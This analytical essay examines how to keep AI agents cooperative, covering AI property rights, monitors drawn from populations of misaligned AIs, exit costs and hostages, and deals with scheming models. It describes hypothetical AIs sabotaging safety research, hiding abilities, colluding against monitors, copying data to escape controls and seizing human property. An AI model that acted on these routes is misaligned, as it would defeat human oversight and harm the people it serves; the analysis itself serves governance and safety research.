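Even AIs that did not need to trade with humans might leave human property alone, for fear that their own would be taken next. Assadi supports this argument in *The case for AI property rights* by comparing humans with whom AIs do not need to trade to the people of Alaska.

Alaska contains property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterward, so people would stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops between 1918 and 1921, industrial output fell by 80 percent, according to Assadi's AXRP interview. Russia was also suffering from a world war and a civil war, though, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

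The argument depends on how much an AI's own risk rises when it helps to take human property. Suppose an AI earns 10 per period from what it owns and could raise that to 12 by joining a seizure. With δ = 0.8, its current income is worth 50 and the higher income 60. If the seizure also creates a 10 percent chance in each later period that others will take everything the AI has, the higher income is worth only about 43, and the AI does better by leaving humans alone. The two choices are equally good at an added risk of 5 percent per period. AIs gain by taking human property if they can do so without making their own less secure.

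Assadi considers three kinds of AI that might not face this risk. The first is a single AI far ahead of all others, which would have nobody to fear. Such an AI could emerge if AI research sped itself up explosively, which Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance. Assadi instead expects AIs to join the human economy gradually, because their skills are so uneven. Some of the examples quickly became outdated, such as the claim that models can't yet do a junior developer's job.

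AIs that were exceptionally good at coordinating could also seize property together and trust one another afterward. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate perfectly. Neural networks are hard to inspect, even for the AI that runs on them, and if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their agreement, one might hide a back door in it. Large gaps in skill also don't always lead to theft. For example, Amazon doesn't steal from people who sell ice cream on the beach, though it is far better organized than they are.

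The remaining possibility is a rule that protects AIs' property simply because they are AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs would find such a rule easy to adopt. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, or worry that he will rob his neighbors next. AIs might also be able to make agreements that humans couldn't join, by reading one another's minds to check for honesty or redesigning themselves so that other AIs could trust them.

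Assadi answers that the world can be divided into sides in many other ways, and that mixed groups of humans and AIs could form just as naturally. But one of Assadi's historical examples supports the critics. When the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land, other tribes became less willing to negotiate, and the wars against them became more costly. The settlers bore those costs, but their property rights among themselves survived.

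The strongest AIs might also be tempted to rob weaker ones. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan points out that an AI could run more copies of itself on the computers it seized, while Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't copy themselves there. Assadi replies that weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, or refuse to work for the same pay if they saw humans being robbed. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple work, so the strong AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. These deterrents protect humans only while strong AIs need weaker ones that might someday be in the same position as the humans.

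Assadi thinks seizure is most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly confronts humans, and less likely if AIs work in many mixed organizations. How AI commerce develops could therefore matter as much as its size. If AIs and humans use the same registries, courts and banks, an AI can't easily weaken the humans' protection without weakening its own. A separate system for AIs would make it easier to exclude humans.

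### When the monitors are AIs too

Laws that protect humans also need an enforcer. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either a constraint inside the AI that the law governs or another AI, in which case it matters whether that other AI cares about humans. AI enforcers may become less reliable as the population of AIs changes.

In Mohseni's model of this process, variants of AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share x, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The monitors could be customers who stop buying from it or developers who retire it. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty is smaller than what aligned variants give up, which means that

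σq < x.

If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, the misaligned ones don't report anything. Detection then falls from q₀, its level when every monitor is aligned, to q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share of the population. This creates a tipping point at

z† = 1 − x/(σq₀).

Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 25 percent of their resources, a cheat that is caught loses half of its resources, and monitors would catch 80 percent of cheats if every monitor were aligned. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.25/0.4, or 37.5 percent misaligned. When 30 percent of the AIs are misaligned, their expected penalty is 28 percent of their resources, which is more than the aligned AIs give up, so their share shrinks. When 40 percent are misaligned, the expected penalty falls to 24 percent, and they take over.

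If more capable AIs hid their conduct better and the detection rate of aligned monitors fell to 60 percent, the tipping point would drop to about 17 percent. At 50 percent detection, misaligned variants would spread from any starting share. The population is also more fragile when aligned variants leave more to humans, because they then have less to grow with. If they left humans only 10 percent, the tipping point at the original detection rate would be 75 percent.

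A few very generous AIs can't make up for the rest. Each AI that cares about humans benefits when another provides for them, so each has a reason to leave the giving to others. Mohseni finds that if AIs grow by keeping resources, a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources of its own is enough to reduce the human share until humans are no better off than they were before AI.

These results assume that AIs spread by keeping resources for themselves. Today people decide which models to copy, and they can choose models that treat people well. As AI customers replace human ones, fewer of the customers choosing models will have a stake in how those models treat humans.

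Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. In the example, outside monitors that always caught 80 percent of cheats would keep the expected penalty at 40 percent, so misaligned variants would decline even if they were already in the majority. The logistics firms could have people, or a model from another developer, check their agent's accounts. A second copy of the agent would be a poor auditor because whatever led the first to cheat would probably affect the second too.

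## Making departure costly

Monitoring deters an agent only if it has something to lose, and a high outside option leaves it with little. The firms can restore the deterrent by arranging for the agent to give up something valuable when it goes. Call the value of that loss L, and suppose for now that the agent suffers it at once, whether it betrays the firms or leaves openly. Betrayal is then worth 16 + δv/(1 − δ) − L, so the agent does at least as well by cooperating if

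L ≥ 16 + δv/(1 − δ) − 10/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.8, the right side is 4v − 34. To prevent an open departure, the loss must be at least (v − 10)/(1 − δ), which is 5v − 50.

| Outside option v | Loss needed to prevent betrayal | Loss needed to prevent open departure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 14 | 22 | 20 |
| 16 | 30 | 30 |

Each increase of 1 in v adds 4 to the loss needed to prevent betrayal, because the agent would collect the extra income in every later period. A fixed loss therefore prevents betrayal only up to a certain value of v. For example, a loss of 14 is enough until v passes 12.

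Once v is above 10, a more patient agent is harder for the firms to keep, because it cares more about the extra income it would gain by leaving. At v = 12, the loss needed to keep it from leaving is 8 if δ is 0.5, 14 if δ is 0.8 and 44 if δ is 0.95.

A delay before an agent can earn income elsewhere also makes leaving costly. Suppose an agent that betrays the firms earns nothing for k periods while it finds computers and customers. With δ = 0.8, betrayal is then worth 16 + 0.8ᵏ × 4v. Staying is worth 50, so the agent gains nothing by betraying the firms if v is at most 8.5/0.8ᵏ. This limit is 10.6 for one period without income, 13.3 for two and 16.6 for three.

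### What the agent would leave behind

A non-portable resource is something an agent uses inside an arrangement and cannot take with it when it leaves. The simplest example is leased computing. If the firms own the computers and lease them to the agent by the week, an agent that leaves cannot run until it finds another supplier. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) describes a similar device in franchising. A franchiser may own the land under each outlet and rent it out on a short lease, so that a franchisee that cheats has to move and loses whatever it spent on the site. The lease deters cheating because the franchisee would lose that money, so a computer lease is a weaker deterrent for an agent that has installed nothing special on the machines. That agent loses only the time it takes to rent others.

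Moving also frees a software agent from any controls built into the old computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses containment software that blocks forbidden actions at a level the agent's own programs can't reach. This software has no effect on an agent whose operator runs it elsewhere. A robot is easier to keep under such controls, because its permissions can depend on a chip in its body.

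The firms also hold the passwords, delivery accounts and customer records the agent uses. They can cancel a password in seconds, but they can't take back data the agent has already copied, so they could limit it to looking up one customer at a time and block bulk downloads. The agent could replace the accounts by joining another employer that has its own. That would be harder if many businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents. Any organization can adopt this rule by itself, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. An agent that lost its registration could then work only for businesses without the rule.

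When an agent's track record counts on only one platform, the platform controls it, and an agent that leaves has to earn trust again elsewhere unless new customers accept its old ratings. This penalizes honest departures as much as betrayals, while a record the agent can take with it penalizes only betrayals. Firms that worry mainly about betrayal may therefore do better with a portable record, and firms that need to keep the agent may do better with one that is tied to the platform.

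Tools and partners can also become worth more inside one relationship than anywhere else. Economists call these relationship-specific assets. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press installed for one publisher. The publisher pays $5,500 a day and running the press costs $1,500, which leaves the press's owner $4,000. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day, so the owner would lose $3,000 a day if the publisher left. If a second publisher nearby were willing to pay $3,500, the owner would lose only $2,000.

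For the logistics agent, the equivalent of the press might be scheduling software written around the firms' warehouses and drivers who have learned to work with it. The exit cost is the difference between what these are worth in the current arrangement and in their next best use, whatever they cost to create. An agent that can rewrite its software for a new client in a day loses one day's work, but teaching new drivers may take longer.

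Some assets, such as company shares, patents and the right to collect a debt, exist only because a legal system recognizes them, and courts and official registries can enforce or cancel these claims. Today the operator would own such assets, so the operator would lose them if an agent fled from the courts. If the law let AI systems own property, the agent would forfeit its own. It could prepare by selling the assets for digital money it controlled directly, finding a person to hold them on its behalf, or moving them to a country that wouldn't enforce a judgment against it.

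Non-portable resources can benefit the agent too, because they make it safer for the firms to invest in the relationship. Thomas and Worrall show that a party may invest too little if its investment increases what the other could take by leaving. Suppose the firms could teach the agent something that would raise joint output by 2 per period but also raise v by 3. With δ = 0.8, the pay needed to keep the agent honest would rise by 2.4, so the firms wouldn't teach it. If they could instead put the knowledge into a tool that works only on their own systems, v would stay the same and the two sides could share the extra 2. *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2018) finds, in a related model, that risk-averse partners may permanently keep one side's investment below the efficient level to limit the other's outside option.

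### Hostages in exchange

Rulers once exchanged hostages to make their promises believable. Williamson argues that businesses still use economic equivalents, such as a money bond, and that the party giving the hostage can gain from it.

In Williamson's model, a supplier has to build specialized equipment before a buyer knows how much it will want the product. Suppose the equipment costs 10, production costs another 20, and the product will be worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier has to charge about 35.5 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than that, even if it is worth more than the 20 it costs to produce. If the buyer instead offers a hostage, a payment of 10 that it forfeits to the supplier if it cancels, the supplier can break even by charging 30. The buyer now cancels only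 when the product is worth less than 20, and its average gain rises from 20.8 to 22, even after subtracting the forfeited payments.

The logistics agent could gain in the same way, because the firms would trust it with more. With δ = 0.8 and v = 9, they could safely give it only jobs where the extra gain from stealing was at most 4. An exit cost of 14 raises that limit to 18. An agent that planned to stay might therefore accept an exit cost in return for a bigger job.

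A hostage can keep an agent honest even when there is no future business to protect. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) analyzes a game, played once, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honor or abuse that trust. The trusted player does better by honoring it if abuse would forfeit a hostage worth more than the gain from abuse. For the logistics agent, that gain is 16 − 10 = 6.

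So a hostage worth a little over 6 would prevent betrayal at any level of v, if the firms return it after an honest departure. It would also prevent the unravelling that a known departure date causes, because the agent would have a reason to behave well in its last period. It wouldn't stop the agent from leaving openly; preventing that would still require a loss of 5v − 50. The hostage has to grow if the agent learns to steal more. The firms must also keep it until their checks would have exposed a betrayal, so if detection takes 30 days, they should hold it for 30 days after the agent leaves.

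Raub distinguishes this binding effect from two others, compensation and signaling. An employee who agrees to repay training costs on quitting early also compensates the employer. Buying a house near the job doesn't compensate anyone, but it suggests that the employee doesn't expect an offer from far away. Similarly, an agent's willingness to accept an exit cost is some evidence that its outside option is poor, though an agent that had found a way to avoid the cost would accept it just as readily.

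A drawback of very large hostages is that an agent can lose one without cheating. If a flood stopped the logistics agent's deliveries and the firms mistook this for cheating, the agent would lose its hostage. It might demand higher pay to cover that risk.

The holder may also invent a reason to keep the hostage. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. The king should send the one other people find less attractive, since the holder will be less tempted to keep her. By the same logic, what the agent forfeits by leaving should be valuable to it and worth little to the firms. The firms would gain nothing by wrongly canceling the agent's record on a platform, but they might want an excuse to confiscate its computers. However, a hostage worth little to the firms doesn't compensate them if the agent does cheat.

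### How the holder can exploit the agent

Once the agent would lose by leaving, the firms can worsen its terms without driving it away. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the printing example, the publisher could claim that business was bad and cut its payment from $5,500 to just above the $3,500 its rival would offer. The owner would still do better by accepting.

Suppose the firms expect v to reach 14 eventually, so they set up an exit cost of 22 while v is still 9. The agent will now stay honest for any pay of at least (16 + 4 × 9 − 22)/5 = 6. If the firms cut its pay from 10 to 6, they gain 4 per period, but the value of staying falls from 50 to 30. The exit cost then leaves no margin for the rise they expected, so any increase in v will make betrayal worthwhile unless they raise the pay again.

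The cut also gives the agent a strong reason to find a way around the exit cost. Betrayal without that cost is worth 52 to the agent. At a pay of 10, staying was worth 50, so avoiding the cost would have gained it only 2. At a pay of 6, staying is worth 30, so the gain is 22. The agent would spend up to that much on backup computers, secret copies of data or contacts with other employers. Klein and colleagues likewise expect people who fear exploitation to keep standby facilities that would otherwise waste money, and to avoid investments that tie them to one partner.

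Countries react to pressure in this way too. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant power that influences other countries by threatening to cut their access to its trade and finance. Those countries protect themselves by depending on it less, which can split the world economy inefficiently. The dominant power may therefore gain by committing to use less coercion, since more countries then stay in its network. The logistics firms could similarly promise not to cut the agent's pay while the exit cost is in place. They would need to back that promise, perhaps by letting an outside arbitrator release the agent's assets if they broke it.

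Software could impose exit costs automatically. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that AI agents can put their assets under a shared program that releases an agent's assets only if the other parties consent. In the paper's model, an agreement that is hard to leave is never a trap, because nobody makes mistakes or has private information, and circumstances never change. None of these assumptions holds for a real agent whose abilities are growing. The paper also warns that a stable agreement among agents may be a cartel from outsiders' point of view.

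Klein and colleagues' main remedy for hold-up is common ownership, since a publisher that owns its press has no separate press owner to exploit it. They admit that this works less well for skills, because an employee who alone knows how to maintain a machine can still cheat the machine's owner. An AI agent could also cheat its owner if it had goals of its own and the owner couldn't check its work.

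### When the firms cannot do without the agent

The publisher can also depend on the owner of the press. In the printing example, if the publisher had no other press available, the owner could claim that the press had broken down and demand more money. This danger is greatest when delay is expensive. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers usually don't. Books are less urgent, and a printer anywhere in the country can produce them.

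The logistics firms can make 8 per period without the agent, which limits its pay to 12. Suppose they dismiss their human dispatchers and can make only 3 alone. The agent could then demand up to 17. The firms' threat to stop dealing with it would also be less believable, because at the agent's present pay of 10, they would lose 7 per period by cutting it off, rather than 2.

A specialized supplier can also become a monopolist after the buyer has chosen it. Rasmusen (2016), in *Why Use Requirement Contracts?*, explains that once one supplier has paid to adapt its product to a buyer, a rival won't pay to do the same, because competition would then drive the price too low to recover the cost. The buyer's best protection is to fix the price beforehand.

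Even a long-term contract may not prevent departure. In 1955, Tampa Electric signed a 20-year contract for coal at a minimum of $6.40 a ton and spent $3 million more on its new power plant than an oil-burning one would have cost. Just before the first delivery, the sellers refused to supply the coal and argued that the contract was illegal. Tampa Electric's replacement contract allowed a price of up to $8.80. The company eventually won in the Supreme Court, but firms might have no such remedy against an AI agent.

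A promise to stay protects the party that receives it, but it can also let that party demand better terms. General Motors once promised to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years (Klein 2009, *Asset Specificity and Holdups*). The promise protected Fisher's investment in specialized equipment, because General Motors could no longer threaten to switch suppliers. But it would also have let Fisher raise its prices freely, so General Motors insisted on price limits. Similarly, an agent that gives up the right to leave may want the firms to give up the right to replace it, and the firms would then need protection against its demands.

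The lock-in can spread beyond one group of firms. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) builds on economist Brian Arthur's theory that a technology can become hard to abandon because it grows more attractive as more people adopt it. The paper argues that social norms can lock in the same way, even when they leave everyone worse off. If most firms use agents for dispatching, fewer people will train as dispatchers, and a firm that wants to go back to human staff may find nobody to hire.

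The logistics firms could keep a small team practiced at the agent's work, or keep a second agent from another developer. If the agent set the terms, it would leave the firms only what they could make without it. A team that kept that amount at 8 per period instead of 3 would be worth 5 per period to them, even if it never had to take over.

### Who controls what the agent cannot replace

How much an agent loses by leaving depends on who else can supply what the arrangement provides. Suppose access to a warehouse is worth 6 per period to the agent and costs the owner 1 to provide. An owner with no competitors can charge up to 6. If a competing owner offers an identical warehouse, the price falls to 1, although access is still worth 6 to the agent. The agent also loses nothing if one owner shuts it out, because it can use the other warehouse.

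Mohseni proves a general version of this result. If an AI can buy an input it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, no matter how much the AI depends on the input. Dependence gives leverage only to suppliers that nobody can undercut, such as a single owner or a coalition that sells jointly.

A coalition is fragile, though. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to Hungary's battery industry, notes that nobody can cut buyers off from an input they can get through several channels. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a country's power over others rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply, so its targets can recover much of their security by diversifying a little. If ten cloud companies agreed to cut off agents that cheat but an eleventh kept serving them,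 a cheating agent might lose only the difference in price.

Advanced chips and data centers are the most likely chokepoints for AI. The leverage they provide depends on market share and, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), on the cost of switching, the stocks that buyers hold and the time needed to build new factories. A substitute chip may require new software and retrained engineers, which protects existing suppliers. That protection would weaken if AI agents could rewrite the software. Control is also divided between countries, because the United States has many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asia for manufacturing, memory and packaging.

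Mohseni's result implies that governing AI through control of computing would preserve human leverage, but the leverage would belong to whoever had the control. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about humans. Long before then, everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal. People could then be better off on average than before AI, even though most were worse off.

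How the rest of the population fares depends on how the controlling group treats them. Mohseni therefore recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits, as well as one of safety. The logistics firms have a small version of the same problem. A cloud company could stop their agent from running, but this is an exit cost only if the company would do it when the agent betrays the firms. The firms could ask for that commitment in the hosting contract.

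### Testing whether an exit cost is real

Heavy use of a resource doesn't prove that an agent would suffer without it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman and most later researchers measured trade volume instead. The firms would make the same mistake if they judged the agent's dependence by its computing bill.

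A better test is to cut off a copy of the agent, under supervision, and time how long it takes to become equally productive with other computers, accounts and tools. With δ = 0.8, a gap of two periods is enough to keep the agent from leaving as long as v is at most 13.3. The agent may work slowly on purpose if it knows about the test. Giving the same task to a model from another developer could help check the result.

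They should also check whether the agent could avoid the loss. A lease that is about to expire does not deter departure, because the agent will lose the computers anyway. Data does not work as a hostage if a copy already exists outside the firms' systems, nor does a licence that the operator can transfer to a new agent.

The holder must be able and willing to impose the loss. The firms could practice canceling every password within an hour and work out what a month without the agent would cost them. If they couldn't bear that cost, the agent has reason to doubt the threat. They should also tell the agent in advance what it would lose, because a penalty it doesn't know about can't influence its choice.

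Upgrading the agent can make an exit cost ineffective, even one that has passed all these tests. If the old version needed three periods to recover and the new one needs only one, the highest v at which the agent stays honest falls from 16.6 to 10.6, even if no other employer has raised its offer.

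## Changing the terms as the agent grows

Besides using exit costs to make leaving worse, the firms can make staying better. Economists recommend raising the agent's pay when its outside option would otherwise be better than staying, and promising part of the reward for later.

### Raising pay just enough

With δ = 0.8, paying the logistics agent 10 keeps it honest until v passes 8.5. If v settles at 9, the firms have to pay 3.2 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.4 to remove the agent's incentive to betray them, and anything above that gives away surplus unnecessarily.

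This rule comes from work by Thomas and Worrall and by Narayana Kocherlakota on parties who insure each other against changes in income but can leave at any time. The terms stay the same until one party would do better by leaving, and then they move just far enough to make that party indifferent between staying and leaving. They don't move back when the better offer disappears, unless the other party would otherwise leave. Once a party is indifferent, the new terms don't depend on anything that happened before, which Thomas and Worrall describe as an "amnesia" property. For example, an agent that used to earn 6 and one that used to earn 10 would both move to 10.4.

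A party that dislikes risk will accept less pay on average if the pay is steady. An agent indifferent to risk wouldn't, so the firms would have less reason to keep its pay up when v fell.

A promise of future raises also helps before the raises begin. When v rose by 1 per period and pay stayed at 10, the agent betrayed the firms as soon as v reached 6. Suppose instead that v will stop rising at 11, and the firms promise to pay 3.2 plus 0.8 times the next period's v whenever that total exceeds 10. The two sides produce 20 together, and the firms could make 8 without the agent.

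| Outside option v | Agent's pay | Firms' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 and 11 | 12 | 0 |

At v = 6 the agent still earns 10, but future raises now make staying worth about 55.0. Betrayal is worth about 53.4, so the agent stays.

### Paying later

A promised payment discourages betrayal in every period until the agent receives it, so delaying pay can strengthen the agent's reasons to stay at no extra cost to the firms. Thomas and Worrall compare this to a "growing carrot".

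Suppose v is 9 and the firms pay a constant 10.4. Staying and betraying are both worth 52 to the agent, so any rise in v would make betrayal worthwhile. The firms could instead pay 4 in the first period and 12 in every later period. Staying is still worth 52 at the start, and the firms' total gain is 8 under either plan. But from the second period on, staying is worth 60, so the agent would remain honest even if v unexpectedly rose to 11.

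Ray proved that this pattern holds generally when one party can cheat and the temptation matters. However the two sides divide the gains at first, every efficient self-enforcing agreement reaches, after a finite time, the terms that are best for the party that could cheat. Bargaining power affects only what happens before then. In one version of the employment model, the worker at first is paid just enough to cover the effort and does a little more work each period. The employer's profit per period rises through most of this phase, then drops to zero when the worker starts to receive everything the job produces.

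Delayed pay is a weak incentive for an impatient agent. With δ = 0.6 and v = 9, the agent would need 11.5 in the first period even if it expected 12 in every later period. An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon is impatient in this sense. Thomas and Worrall cite work by Opp and Zhu in which the two parties discount the future at different rates and the agent can run off with part of its pay. The need to pay late to encourage good conduct then conflicts with the advantage of paying early, and the terms may shift back and forth.

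### When the agent already has the whole surplus

Raises and delayed rewards both stop working once v passes 11. The firms will still pay at most 12, which is enough to keep the agent honest only up to that point. If everyone can see that v will pass 11, cooperation unravels backward from that date, as it did before.

Growth in joint output would raise the limit. Each rise of 1 in v adds 0.8 to the pay needed to keep the agent honest, so output has to rise by at least 0.8 to cover it. If the two sides produced 24 instead of 20, the firms could pay up to 16, and the agent would stay honest until v passed 16.

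The firms' own promises become doubtful before the surplus runs out. Under the plan that pays 4 and then 12, they gain nothing from the agent after the first period, and they could gain 8 by replacing it with a new one at 4. Ray accepts that if replacement is free, only terms that stay constant over time can last. Delayed rewards survive if replacement costs at least 8 in this example, or if other agents can see the firms break their word and punish them for it. Switching to a newer AI model may cost very little, so the firms would probably have to rely on their reputation among agents.

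Ray also assumes that the employer always honors the current period's terms. Once the agent was earning 12, a firm that could withhold pay after the work was done would lose nothing by doing so. Firms could remove that risk by paying in advance.

### Letting AI systems own what they earn

A raise gives the agent no reason to stay if somebody else can take the money, and today the agent's owner could take all of it. If the agent expects to keep only three-quarters of its 10, it in effect earns 7.5, and the highest v at which it stays honest falls from 8.5 to about 5.4.

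Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. Contracts would be of little use to an AI that could not own property, because anyone could seize what it had earned. If the AI could not sue, a human could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms.

In their model of the present situation, a human attack includes shutting down or retraining an AI, and an AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

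| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000.

The three rights add the option of trade. In a single exchange without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither side performs. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each side gets 3 when both perform and 2 when only one does, so both perform. The two sides can repeat such exchanges as long as neither attacks. With enough exchanges and patience, the total exceeds the 5,000 that a one-sided attack would bring.

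| With rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The AI now does better by trading if it expects humans to trade. But if it expects them to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, and the main danger is that one side attacks because it fears the other will.

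The more trade is worth, the more the AI can fear a human attack and still prefer peace. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side, the AI prefers it only if it puts the chance of an attack below about 9 percent. At 6,000 the limit is 50 percent, and at 10,000 it is 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, which would make peace the obvious choice. They also think the law could reassure both sides, especially if humans granted the rights early. Humans would then be giving up value they could still have taken by force, which would make their intentions easier to believe.

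The payoffs are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence about AI. Salib and Goldstein cite research on people, including a randomized trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general idea that commerce discourages conflict, but the voters had no incentive comparable to the payoff of 5,000 for destroying the other side.

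Legal rights would also improve the agent's outside option, because it could open its own account and sign its own contracts. If this raised v from 6 to 9, a pay of 10 would no longer be enough to keep the logistics agent from betraying the firms. They would have to raise its pay as well as let it keep the money.

Salib and Goldstein recognize that rights could make AI systems more powerful, so they would withhold any right to self-improvement, reproduction or full privacy. They add that the law can fine an AI, or ban it from trading, only if the AI has something to lose. The law might forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to uncontrollable power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

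### Why bare protections are less credible

A more modest law would protect AI systems from deletion, shutdown and changes to their goals, but let owners keep control of the systems' work. In Salib and Goldstein's model of this law, humans choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone. If humans exploit it and it obeys, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change.

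This peace is fragile and would fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. An exploited AI and its owners would then have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so no division would satisfy both.

The AI also has good reason to doubt that the protections will last. Everything they give the AI comes at humans' expense, so the more generous they are, the more humans would gain by withdrawing them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. But trade gives humans a reason to keep the AI's rights in place, because withdrawing them would also end future exchanges. This holds only while the AI still has a use for human work or property, which may depend on comparative advantage.

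The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left in which the loser could sue. An ordinary court can enforce a contract for something as small as a vaccine or an hour of computing.

### How powerful an AI the proposal can handle

Salib and Goldstein intend the proposal for the middle of three classes of AI, moderate-power systems that might escape human control but still have something to lose. Rights make little difference to the safety of low-power systems, which humans can control anyway. High-power systems could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves or have nothing to gain from trade with it. Salib and Goldstein concede that with these systems "we are dead either way," whether humans grant them rights or not.

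Giving rights to a moderate-power system could do harm if the system used its earnings to become a high-power one. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is worth taking, because their model predicts conflict with moderate-power systems that have no rights. Their conclusion depends on that prediction. If humans could have kept control of such a system for years without giving it rights, letting it build up wealth would only add to the danger.

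An AI could benefit from some property indirectly without new legislation. Arbel and colleagues describe a form of company, the A-corp, that AI systems would run. It could employ even an AI with quite different goals by limiting the AI's permissions and letting it use a small share of the company's resources as it liked. The AI wouldn't own that share, so it would have to trust whoever controlled the company.

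### Deals with an AI that expects a successor

An AI company could also make a deal with one of its own models. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes this for models that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to make much progress toward them. In the post's hypothetical example, a model sabotages safety research in March 2028, and its developer never finds out. That December, the developer deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over.

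The first model in this story has poor alternatives to a deal. By the post's definition, an early schemer has no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects more capable models to make it obsolete. To have any influence after that, it needs a successor that takes power and shares its goals. The successor might happen to have the same goals, but this doesn't help an AI that cares about itself, and the developer could make a match less likely by changing the training data. The successor might reward the older model for its help, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. The older model could also try to shape the successor's goals in secret, but its developer has already failed to do this while working openly and with far more chances to learn from mistakes.

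Such an AI has several things to offer in a deal. It could prove that it is misaligned, for example by demonstrating an ability it had pretended not to have. It could stop sabotaging research, reveal security holes, or disclose the signals its copies use to recognize one another. It could also give good advice, or promise not to try to seize power.

The developer would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI and the trustees might spend the money on a cause the AI favors, or on computing power it could use to work out what it values. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow for years, until people have tools good enough to establish whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The developer would have to save the model's weights and records so that people could check this later. An AI that expected payment from a future under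 human control would also have a reason to help bring that future about, although an impatient AI would want the money immediately.

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1 percent chance of taking everything. It should accept any payment worth more than 1 percent of future resources, or 2 percent if it thinks humans are only 50 percent likely to pay. If its help would cut the chance of a later AI takeover from 30 to 20 percent, humans would gain far more than the payment. At the same level of trust, an AI with a 40 percent chance of taking over would want 80 percent, and one with a chance above 50 percent would refuse any offer. An AI with bounded goals might still accept, but humans would need to make a deal with an AI that values resources proportionally before it becomes that powerful.

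### What could prevent a deal

Even a weak AI might want something the developer can't deliver. A company can offer its own money and computing power, but it has no authority to promise a share of the future on behalf of a government or humanity. The opportunity to make a deal may also be brief, because one upgrade could turn an AI that the company can control without paying into one that would reject any offer the company could afford. Some AIs might want things nobody should give them, such as the power to be cruel, while others might want so little that it would be wrong to make them earn it.

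Distrust can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose an AI would reveal its misalignment for a guaranteed payment of 4, and the evidence is worth 10 to the developer. If each side thinks the other is 60 percent likely to keep its word, the AI will ask for at least 6.7 and the developer will offer at most 6.

Discussing an offer is risky for a misaligned AI, since a developer that learns of the misalignment could retrain it and pay nothing. A developer could reduce this risk by telling all its models to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that negotiating revealed nothing. But the AI gives something up even if the developer pays. Peter Salib points out in Transformer's 2026 news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that a model that confesses invites its developer to modify it or keep it out of use, so it has no part in later cooperation.

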